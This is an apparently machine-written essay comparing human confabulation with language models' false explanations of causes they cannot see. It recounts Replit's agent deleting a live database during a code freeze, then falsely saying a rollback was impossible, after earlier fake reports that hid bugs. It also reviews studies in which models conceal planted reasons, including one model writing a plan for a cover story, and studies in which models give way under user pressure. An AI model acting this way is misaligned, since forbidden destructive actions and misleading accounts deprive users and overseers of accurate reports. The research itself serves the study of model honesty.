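# Human confabulation and language models' explanations of anomalies they cannot see

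## What confabulation is, and what a language model can observe

Confabulation is giving a false account while believing it to be true. German-speaking neurologists brought the term into medicine in the early 1900s to describe the false memories of patients with brain damage. Later writers extended it to other sincere but unfounded claims, including some that healthy people make about themselves. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods. When applied to a model, the term describes only its output and does not imply belief or experience. A model seems most like the patients with brain damage when someone asks it to explain an odd event that has a hidden cause, meaning a cause the model cannot observe.

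### The Replit rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. During a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes, the agent deleted his application's live database, which by SaaStr's count held records of 1,206 executives and roughly 1,200 companies. The obvious remedy was a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. According to the agent's reply, a rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. In a 19 July post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

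Replit's public "quick start" documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also reverts database changes. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and neither SaaStr nor The Register mentions any attempt at a rollback before the agent replied. The agent's answer was wrong for this database, though it would have been right for many others.

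Lemkin called this lying, and he had some grounds to, since he had already complained of fake data and fake reports that covered up bugs. But he seems to have allowed for an innocent explanation of the rollback claim as well. Fortune (2025) reported that he believed the agent had either made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. The missing documentation favours the second explanation, but it doesn't explain the fake reports.

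When Lemkin asked about the deletion itself in the same exchange, the agent said it had panicked at database queries that had come back empty. Fortune listed the panic among the things the agent "admitted", which gives the statement too much credit. Anyone could check the claim about the rollback by trying one, as Lemkin did, but the claim about panic can't be checked because nobody has a record of why the network issued the destructive command.

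An anomaly in a system that a model is asked about therefore differs from an anomaly in the model's own output or conduct, because the cause of the first is usually recorded somewhere, while the cause of the second may not be recorded at all. To score a model's explanation of the second kind, researchers have to plant a cause that produces the anomaly, hide it from the model, and compare the explanation with what they did.

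### The clinical picture

The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch published part of an interview with HW, a confabulating patient, in *Confabulation*. HW was 61 and had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage and the operation to treat it. He said he had been married for about four months, when it had been over thirty years. He gave his children's ages more or less correctly, the eldest being 32. When the interviewer asked how he had these children after four months of marriage, HW laughed and answered that he and his wife had adopted them.

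Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation, HW's honest answer to a question. He calls the adoption a secondary one, which HW produced to reconcile his first answer with a fact that contradicted it. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation that retells the case, treats such answers as sincere hypotheses that are plausible given what the patient still knows. Secondary confabulation is the closest clinical parallel to a model's explanation of an anomaly. HW's answer conflicts with a fact, and he supplies an explanation even though he cannot inspect the cause of the conflict, his own damaged memory.

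Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying" because the patient, unlike a liar, neither knows the truth nor means to hide it. Hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause, and HW neither saw nor heard anything that was not there. Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. StatPearls, a medical reference work, separates false memories from false beliefs but allows that the two may lie on one spectrum. Moscovitch distinguishes them by the patient's manner. Some deluded patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, whereas a confabulating patient keeps or drops the story with much the same indifference, at least until he starts to act on it.

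Confabulation differs from ordinary error partly in degree, since everyone rebuilds memories from fragments and gets some of them wrong. In a standard word-list test, healthy adults produce about one false word on average over all the recall trials. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) reports one patient who produced 65. A single answer can be impossible to classify as confabulation or ordinary error. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023), the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman describes a patient known as C, who thought that the Pope and Marilyn Monroe had both been assassinated. Kopelman includes this among C's confabulations but also calls it an understandable error.

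*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation may represent the facts accurately, so "false memory" is the wrong definition. The definition used here for both patients and models still requires falsity, but the objection matters in practice because a model with no access to a cause can still guess it correctly. An experiment that scores answers only as right or wrong will count that lucky guess as knowledge.

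### Kinds and causes

In 1987 Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which a question draws out, and spontaneous ones, which arise unprompted. The division is still widely used, though *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* argues that some confabulations fit neither category. It is also hard to apply, because an examiner can never be sure that he did not somehow prompt the patient. The neurologist Armin Schnider and his co-workers therefore adopted a stricter criterion in their 1996 experiments. They counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if he or she had at some point acted on a confabulation, for example by packing a suitcase to go and address parliament.

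By that standard, six of their sixteen amnesic patients confabulated spontaneously, and each kind of confabulation occurred without the other. A 58-year-old woman made no intrusions in the word-list test, yet one morning she packed her case and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed, although her children were adults. A 42-year-old woman made 37 intrusions in the same test but never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Schnider and colleagues concluded that the two kinds were separate disorders, which others had seen as mild and severe degrees of one.

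Schnider later replaced the pair with four forms. The smallest is intrusions in memory tests, which are false items that a patient adds when recalling a list or a story. The woman with 37 intrusions drew mostly on words from other tests, some of which she had taken days before.

Momentary confabulations are the form clinicians report most often. They are false statements in conversation, usually in answer to a question, and they tend to be believable. One patient in the 1996 study did not know the year and made up a story to explain why her hospital had to be in a different city. She talked about unrealistic plans for the day but never acted on them.

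Fantastic confabulations could not plausibly be true. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) reports only one clear case among 29 amnesic patients, a 34-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he talked about spy missions and said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before to kill him.

In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, the patient acts on the false account and is also disoriented. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm, who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files, convinced a court was expecting her. Such ideas mostly come from the patient's real habits.

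Nahum and colleagues found that intrusions occurred independently of the other three forms of confabulation, that momentary confabulations probably have several causes, and that the behaviourally spontaneous form was associated with one specific failure of memory control. If confabulation in patients is several disorders, no single finding about a model can show that it "confabulates as people do", and any comparison has to name the form and the mechanism.

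The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows a deficiency of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in heavy drinkers. Kopelman's patient C drank a bottle of whisky a day. After about ten weeks in a London hospital, he said he had been there for two days and was near the coast of Essex. Another common cause is a ruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery wall) on the anterior communicating artery, which feeds the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Nine of the 29 patients studied by Nahum and colleagues had had such a rupture, including four of the ten who confabulated in a behaviourally spontaneous way. Lack of oxygen, stroke, head injury and encephalitis caused most of the other cases.

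Schnider holds that behaviourally spontaneous confabulation depends on the location of the brain damage rather than its type. Excluding dementia and acute confusion, every known patient with this form and a circumscribed lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets, or to regions directly connected with it. Lesion sites vary far more across all forms of confabulation, with more than twenty areas recorded.

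Confabulation does not always concern the past. Moscovitch notes that some patients whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they see well, and describe in detail a person who is not in the room. Some patients with one side of the body paralysed claim they can do things that require the paralysed limb. These patients are reporting on a faculty that has failed without giving them any sign of it. A model that answers questions about its own malfunction is in a comparable position, at least from the outside.

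### What a model has to go on

Nearly all current chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes how software turns pieces of text into numerical units called tokens, and how the network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which it adjusts based on the surrounding tokens. The numbers the network produces as it processes text are called its activations. It uses them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

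A model's answers therefore draw on two sources, its training and its context. Training is the earlier process that adjusted the network on a very large body of text. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next word, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own previous replies, and whatever its tools have returned. Many recent models also write out reasoning for their own use before they answer, and this reasoning trace joins the context as they write it. Developers can also insert a prefill, which is text that someone else wrote, into the model's turn as if the model had written it.

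What a model learns in training is general and goes out of date. Replit's current documentation page *Data recovery* lists one recovery method for development databases and another for live ones. In July 2025, Lemkin's application used a single database for both. A model that had learned the old arrangement perfectly would misdescribe the new one unless someone put the page into its context.

Much of what shapes an exchange happens outside both sources. The table lists the main kinds of hidden cause and what each normally leaves for the model to read.

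| Hidden cause | What happens | What the context contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | The routine that picks tokens can favour likely ones or let in unlikely ones | The odd word, with no mark to show that it was an unlikely pick |
| Filters | A separate program blocks or replaces a reply on its way to the user | The original reply or the substitute, depending on the product, often without a notice |
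| Edits to the output | A developer or user rewrites part of a reply, or adds a prefill | The altered text, in the place of the model's own |
| Changes to activations | Researchers add or suppress a pattern inside the network | Nothing at first; later, whatever the altered network goes on to write |
| A switch of model | The product hands the conversation to a different model | The other model's replies, laid out as if they were its own |
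| Faults in surrounding software | A tool fails, an attachment goes missing, or a program cuts off the start of the conversation | An empty result, or a gap that looks like the whole |

None of these is necessarily hidden from the model. A developer can write the sampling settings into the instructions or log every filtered reply where the model can read it. What a model can observe therefore depends on the set-up, and for a test to be fair, researchers have to establish this before they call an explanation confabulated. Changes to activations are a special case because they alter the computation that produces the answer. They could in principle affect a model's reports about itself without leaving any trace in the text, and only experiments can show whether those reports are accurate.

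A language model's training text includes a good deal about how language models work, so the model can list sampling, filters and software faults as possible causes of a strange reply. But it cannot tell which of them caused a particular reply. An accurate answer would list the possibilities and say so plainly. The problem arises when the model presents one possibility as what happened.

Schnider's patients, the psychiatrist and the lawyer, had evidence against their stories in the ward and the therapy sessions, but their brains did not use it. A model often has no such evidence when the cause of an anomaly is hidden from it. Its false explanation may then show only that it answered when it should have abstained. A person with a healthy brain might do the same if asked to explain something on the other side of a closed door.

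### The quarrel over the word

A model's false output is usually called a "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation*, object that a hallucination is a perception and that a model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", which they say describes how models generate content from patterns and context and does not imply consciousness. They concede that the word is less widely known and less evocative. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, also prefers "confabulation" and proposes distinguishing ordinary from delusional confabulation.

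The case against the term "hallucination" seems sound, but the case for replacing it with "confabulation" is weaker than it looks, because the clinical definition depends partly on what the patient believes and intends. Anyone who applies the term to a model has to drop that part of the definition and say so. Smith and colleagues also infer too much from the anatomy. Because confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, they liken a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right. Moscovitch does mention right frontal damage as a possible factor, but the evidence that he and Schnider review points mainly to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, and comparing the left and right hemispheres reveals little about those areas.

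Computer scientists have given the word a narrower meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, and false statements that it makes in pursuit of a reward. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in much the same way.

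Under this definition, nobody could classify the Replit agent's reply about the rollback without repeating the exchange several times. A model that gave the same false explanation every time would not be confabulating. Clinicians don't require the answers to vary, and HW kept saying four months through a series of challenges. The clinical sense is more useful for hidden causes because the same misleading context can repeatedly lead a model to the same wrong cause. A detector that looks for varying answers would miss those false explanations.

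Three questions about patients and models remain open: whether the mechanism is alike, whether the clinical tests transfer, and whether the treatments do. A test that compares an account with known facts requires no theory of how the account arose, so it could work on systems that have nothing else in common. Treatments depend more on mechanism. StatPearls lists several, including thiamine for Korsakoff syndrome, keeping a diary, and training in self-monitoring. Thiamine has no counterpart in a model, but any record that a developer places in the context is roughly equivalent to a diary. Replit took a similar step in response to Lemkin's complaint when it gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. That should correct the agent's answer about rollbacks, but it helps less with questions that the documentation does not answer.

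## Explaining an action whose cause is hidden: the interpreter

Nobody could say exactly what had gone wrong in HW's memory to produce his story of adopting his children. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can supply the cause of an action and know that the speaking half of the brain never received it. From such patients, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes up reasons for actions begun elsewhere in the brain. Writers on AI have since compared language models to this interpreter.

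### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, and afterwards the hemispheres can no longer share most of what they see. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

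In the late 1970s Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage boy known as P.S. after this operation. While he looked at the middle of a screen, they briefly flashed a chicken claw on the right, which reached only his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, which reached only his right hemisphere. P.S. then looked over a set of picture cards, visible to both hemispheres, and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and to a shovel with his left hand, to match the snow.

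The experimenters asked P.S. why he had chosen those pictures. He had picked the shovel because of the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. But he readily answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Commands produce the same effect. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes the standard version of the experiment, in which experimenters show the word "walk" to the right hemisphere alone. The patient gets up and walks, then gives a fluent reason, although the speaking hemisphere never saw the instruction. In the best-known case, the patient said he was going to get a Coke.

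Gazzaniga based his inference partly on the fact that P.S. neither said he had no idea nor showed surprise at his left hand. P.S.'s left hemisphere had seen the claw, the two cards and both hands pointing, and his answer accounted for all of it. Gazzaniga concluded that a process in the left hemisphere explains the person's own behaviour by finding a cause that fits the available evidence. He then proposed that the same process runs in everyone, all the time.

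That last step goes well beyond the evidence. Only a few split-brain patients have had a right hemisphere able to follow printed commands or make choices of this kind, and years of epilepsy may have reorganised their brains before surgery. This objection is especially strong against the claim that the process sits in the left hemisphere.

The experimenters had also deliberately hidden the cause when the visible evidence pointed to a wrong one. Someone who reaches for a shovel on a winter morning can usually see the snow, and a process that picks the most likely visible cause would then be right. The experiment shows how P.S. explained an action when he did not know its cause, but not how often healthy people are in that position.

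### Healthy people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which they asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet they described differences in quality and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

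These people could see where each pair of stockings lay, but not how its position affected their judgement, even though no surgery had cut them off from the cause. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from common-sense theories about why anyone would choose one pair over another, and that outsiders who only hear the situation described tend to give the same reasons. On this account, people can explain their choices when asked by using general knowledge, without a special interpreter.

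The stockings study has its own weakness, which is that a shopper's explanation may accurately describe why she chose a pair. Suppose she works from left to right and slightly prefers each new pair to the one before. She ends up with the pair on the right, and "the knit seemed finer" is a fair report of her last comparison, even though the difference was imaginary. Position caused her choice only through an impression that she had and reported.

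In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their co-workers asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to pass them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave confident reasons for the choice. One man who had chosen a woman without earrings said he had made his choice because he liked earrings. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

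Healthy volunteers readily show choice blindness, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on a small number of patients. But the experimenters again arranged the deception, so the complaint about hidden causes still applies. The effect is also weaker where people have firmer views. According to Wu, when experimenters reversed participants' answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes immediately. The false reasons can still have lasting effects. In later studies, people's next choices matched the preferences that experimenters had falsely attributed to them.

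### Swapped choices in people and models

Wu tested for choice blindness in the kind of work people do to train language models. Developers commonly pay annotators to read two replies from a model and pick the better one, then train the model on those picks. Wu recruited 50 people online, showed each of them 20 pairs of replies, and asked them to explain their choice in writing for half of the pairs. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

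One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they apparently remembered some of it. Others wrote something too vague to trace to either reply.

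The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed reply was the wrong one. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine who had never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers who suspect a website glitch have little reason to delay their work by reporting it.

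Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen language models, mostly mid-sized and from 2024 and 2025. For each pair, the model picked a reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu told the model it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

Most of the models therefore did far better than the people, but they had an easier task. A model's first answer was still in its context, so it could catch the error by rereading that answer, whereas the people had only their memories. A fair comparison would give people a copy of what they had written, or delete the model's first answer from the context.

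Wu partly did this in a version where the models first replied with a letter and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an extreme case, then accepting the false attribution in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, and six models caught nearly every false attribution with or without written reasons.

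Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the new message with the words of their earlier reasoning, and that this isn't genuine self-monitoring. That may well be right about DeepSeek-R1. But the model could still read the letter it had chosen, so the condition did not hide the choice, and the result is not a case of lost memory. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the error, because a model can answer "what makes this reply stronger?" by listing the reply's strengths, whichever reply it picked before.

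A single trial in Wu's pilot study most clearly resembles the face experiment. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company, caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In the one it missed, the model had first rejected a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, but called that reply focused and clear after the experimenter said the model had chosen it.

Another condition tested social pressure. The user correctly named the model's choice, said the other reply was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across thirteen models, with two others excluded by Wu because of a coding error. This was not choice blindness, because the model had a correct record of its choice when it changed its answer. But the result affects how to read the other conditions, because a model that defers so easily may also accept a false account of its past out of deference.

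### A reason placed in the reasoning trace

P.S. could not have mentioned the snow, because the speaking half of his brain had not seen it. A model that gives a false reason may also lack access to the real one, or it may have the real one in its context and leave it out, and the reply looks the same in either case.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a cause in the reasoning trace itself. They used 50 requests for short lists, each with one item that a model almost always includes, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the trace a first-person sentence that ruled out the expected item and gave a reason, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence.

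The planted reasons were either extreme or plausible. The extreme reason for leaving out Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. The plausible one was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why it had not mentioned the expected item. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

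| Model | Lists still naming the item, extreme reason | Lists still naming the item, plausible reason | Disclosure, extreme reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, all three models named the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence clearly changed their answers. When asked about omitting the item, they often gave respectable reasons unrelated to the planted sentence, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority judgment of three human raters on 93.6% of a sample of 500 answers.

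The disclosure rates don't separate invented reasons from evasive replies such as "there are many great scientists to choose from". Their denominators may also be too large. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of lists they generated with a planted sentence, so they seem to have asked about the omission even when the item was on the list. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that left the item out, its disclosure rate on those lists would be about 63% rather than 35% for plausible reasons, but still only about 7% for extreme reasons.

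The models may not have been able to see the planted sentence when they answered, because some chat software deletes a reasoning trace once the model has replied. Hao and colleagues do not say whether the traces were deleted in their main runs. Their appendix prints two conversations with DeepSeek-R1 in which the trace was still in the context, and in one of them the new trace again gives resentment of humanity as the reason for leaving Einstein out.

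The main results also suggest that the trace was probably in the context throughout. Nobody would guess hatred of humans from a list of scientists, so Qwen3-235B must have been drawing on the planted sentence when it gave that reason in 17.9% of its answers. A model might guess some of the plausible reasons, such as the sugar in Coca-Cola, but hardly 70.9% of them. The models' failures were therefore mostly failures to disclose a cause that they could read, and these were more common when the cause was disreputable.

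That makes the experiment a poor match for P.S. In the DeepSeek-R1 conversation that recalls the resentment, the trace also contains a plan for a cover story about the dates of Einstein's work, and the reply gives that story. Output that follows from a written plan to mislead does not meet the definition of confabulation. But the set-up encouraged concealment. In both printed conversations, the instructions described the trace as private and invisible to the user, and the planted text presented the omission as the model's own decision. DeepSeek-R1 may simply have continued the character that the researchers had started writing.

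In a case study, Hao and colleagues placed the extreme reason in different parts of the context, this time to exclude Abraham Lincoln from a list of presidents. When the reason was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 said that the user had asked for the omission. When the same text was in the developer's instructions or the trace, the model invented a historical rationale. The study tested only one question on one model, but it suggests that a model may disclose a cause more readily when it can attribute it to someone else.

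Hao and colleagues also examined the activations of Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three models, while it wrote its explanations. Earlier work had found directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Qwen3-8B's activations correlated most strongly with the sycophancy direction, peaking at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for "dishonest". The researchers interpret this as a sign of a systematic pattern behind the false explanations. But they report no comparison with honest explanations from the same model, and a polite answer to a user's challenge might look sycophantic even if it is true.

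Models also leave out causes they can read in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers slipped the answer to a question into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Choices that never existed and answers that came first

Sometimes a question about a past choice has no true answer. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The models were later asked to name their choice, and when the question was repeated, each gave answers spread over the ten options.

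No choice could have existed before the final question, because every run contained exactly the same text up to that point, and the same text puts the same network into the same state. If one run ends in "3" and another in "7", the difference can't come from that earlier state. It arose when the sampling routine picked a token for the answer. The models could have recorded a choice in a reasoning trace, but the experimenter's software wrote the "DONE", so they had no chance to produce one.

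The models could stick to a secret choice when it was stated in the text they were given. When the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, both models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability in their later answers. When a choice was sampled and the experimenter added it to the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had made their choice, and their explanations fit whichever number had already appeared. In a control condition, the instructions also gave a reason for the number, that it was even, and the models reported that reason. Without a reason in the context, they justified the result of a random draw. P.S.'s action had a real cause that he could not see, whereas the models were asked about a decision that nobody had made, and the accurate reply would have been to say so.

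Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied a different problem, reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already largely fixed. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, for example whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and asked them to reason step by step before answering. Just before the first word of reasoning, the researchers recorded the activations. They averaged those that led to a final "yes", averaged those that led to a final "no", and subtracted one from the other:

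w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the network's activations. For a new question, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed along w and used that to predict the answer. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random "yes" case ranked above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On most tasks the score was above 0.9. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote on these puzzles.

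To test whether this direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped correct answers to wrong ones, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. One model normally called a sentence linking the footballer Lionel Messi to basketball implausible. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and then called the sentence plausible.

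This experiment is closer to the snow scene than any other model experiment here. The researchers planted a cause directly in the model's computation, so it appeared nowhere in the text, and the model wrote a false premise that made the result look reasonable. Experimenters can also hide a cause by replacing a word in a model's output.

Coherent stories like the Messi one were not the usual outcome. Cox and colleagues had another model sort the reasoning behind the flipped answers, and they later rechecked a random sample of 200. On the first pass, 47 contained false premises that supported the wrong answer, which the researchers called confabulation. Another 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. The largest group, 108, had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which made them less coherent than P.S.'s story about the chicken shed.

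The experiment has two further limits. The researchers kept pushing up to the final answer, so they may have influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, without changing any earlier commitment. And in the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, the push hardly changed the answers. Its early activations also predicted the answer less well on every task but one. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models make more of the decision during the written reasoning, so less of that reasoning would be justifying a decision already made.

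### One process or two

Barez and colleagues compare models' written reasoning to Gazzaniga's interpreter, and they call the analogy speculative. The analogy combines several claims, and some have stronger evidence than others.

One condition is that whoever gives the explanation cannot access the cause. P.S. could not. For models, the random draw in the secret-choice game was hidden, and the push that Cox and colleagues applied probably was too, at least in the text. The condition fails in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, where the planted sentence was most likely in the context, and in Wu's, where the models could read their own first choice. Those two experiments provide evidence about candour and deference, but only weak evidence about how a model explains what it cannot see.

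The evidence better supports the claim that the explanation comes from visible behaviour and general knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the computation and found that part of it worked like a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Schools teach addition this way, and almost anyone would guess that the sum was done like that. An onlooker could also have made the same type of guess about P.S.'s chicken shed and the supposed differences between the stockings.

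This suggests a stricter test of self-knowledge than checking whether a model's explanation is correct. Researchers could give the same conversation to a second model and ask it to explain the first model's answer. If the second model explains it just as well, the first model's explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge.

P.S. also answered when he could have said he did not know. Models often do the same, though perhaps for a different reason, since training can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

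The analogy is weakest where it implies that a separate process produces the explanation. Gazzaniga studied patients whose two hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, whereas a language model has one network that produces both the answer and the explanation. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanation comes from running the same model again, and gives no more insight into the first output than any other text would. The model runs once for every token of both the answer and the explanation.

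Sarkar also argues that an explanation cannot reflect how the first output arose if the model has no access to information about that process. That is true, but it isn't clear that transformers lack this access. When a transformer processes a later token, it draws on activations from earlier tokens as well as on the words themselves, so some information about how an answer arose can reach the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model uses that information, and the addition example shows that a model sometimes does not. A model may therefore have a route between the answer and the explanation that it doesn't use, whereas in P.S. the surgeon had cut the main route.

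The best evidence for two processes comes from Cox and colleagues. In some of their flipped answers, the model stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion, as though one part of the computation had chosen the answer and another had written the argument. But the written reasoning also affected the answer in the same experiments. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading version on questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. If the two processes were fully separate, changing the reasoning would not change the answer so often. Barez and colleagues also report the view that the written steps are a necessary part of the computation on hard problems, and the logic puzzles are consistent with this.

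Nisbett and Wilson's account suits models better than Gazzaniga's does. It requires only that people explain their own behaviour using theories about behaviour in general, without a dedicated interpreter or a cut between hemispheres. A language model has learned a vast number of such theories from its training text, including many about why people choose one thing over another, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, even one it never made.

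## Losing track of where information came from

People in the choice-blindness experiments accepted choices they had not made as their own, and then explained them. Accepting those choices was a failure of source monitoring, the psychological term for judging where a piece of information came from. One part of source monitoring is reality monitoring, which means telling what one perceived from what one imagined or produced oneself. Someone who gets the source of a memory wrong can confabulate just by reporting the memory honestly, without trying to explain anything.

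### Memories without labels

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that a memory carries no label giving its origin, so the brain has to infer the origin from the memory's other qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more perceptual detail, such as colours and sounds, and more context, such as where and when something happened. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that went into producing them.

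Suppose a woman on a train wonders whether she locked her front door. If she remembers the cold key and a neighbour saying hello, she will probably conclude that she did. If she remembers only reminding herself to lock it, she will be less sure. She can also reason more slowly from other things she knows, such as having left her keys at the office the day before.

The inference can fail in several ways. An imagined event may be vivid enough to pass for a real one. A damaged brain may store too little detail to distinguish the two, or may skip the slower reasoning. An idea that came to mind easily may leave so few traces of effort that it later seems to have come from outside. According to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), this last failure helps explain why people who complete a word pair with an obvious word often later remember being shown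 it.

Any of these failures can produce a confabulation. For example, a patient might think about visiting his brother, recall the thought the next day in enough detail to mistake it for a memory of a real visit, and tell the nurse about the visit. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may recall events they have only talked about as if they had experienced them. Johnson and Raye's account predicts this, though Schnider explains it differently.

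### Two rival accounts

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, by Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte, describes CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome. When a doctor asked how her illness had begun, she said she had had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. The answer sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know her age. Johnson and Raye could say that CA had a memory from childhood and misjudged when it came from. Two other theories also allow that the memory may be genuine, but they explain the error differently.

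Schnider proposes that the brain normally suppresses memories that are irrelevant to the present, a process he calls reality filtering. This requires judging only whether a memory matters now, which a person can do without knowing which past episode it belongs to. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions did once have patients to see. On Schnider's account, her brain failed to signal that she no longer did.

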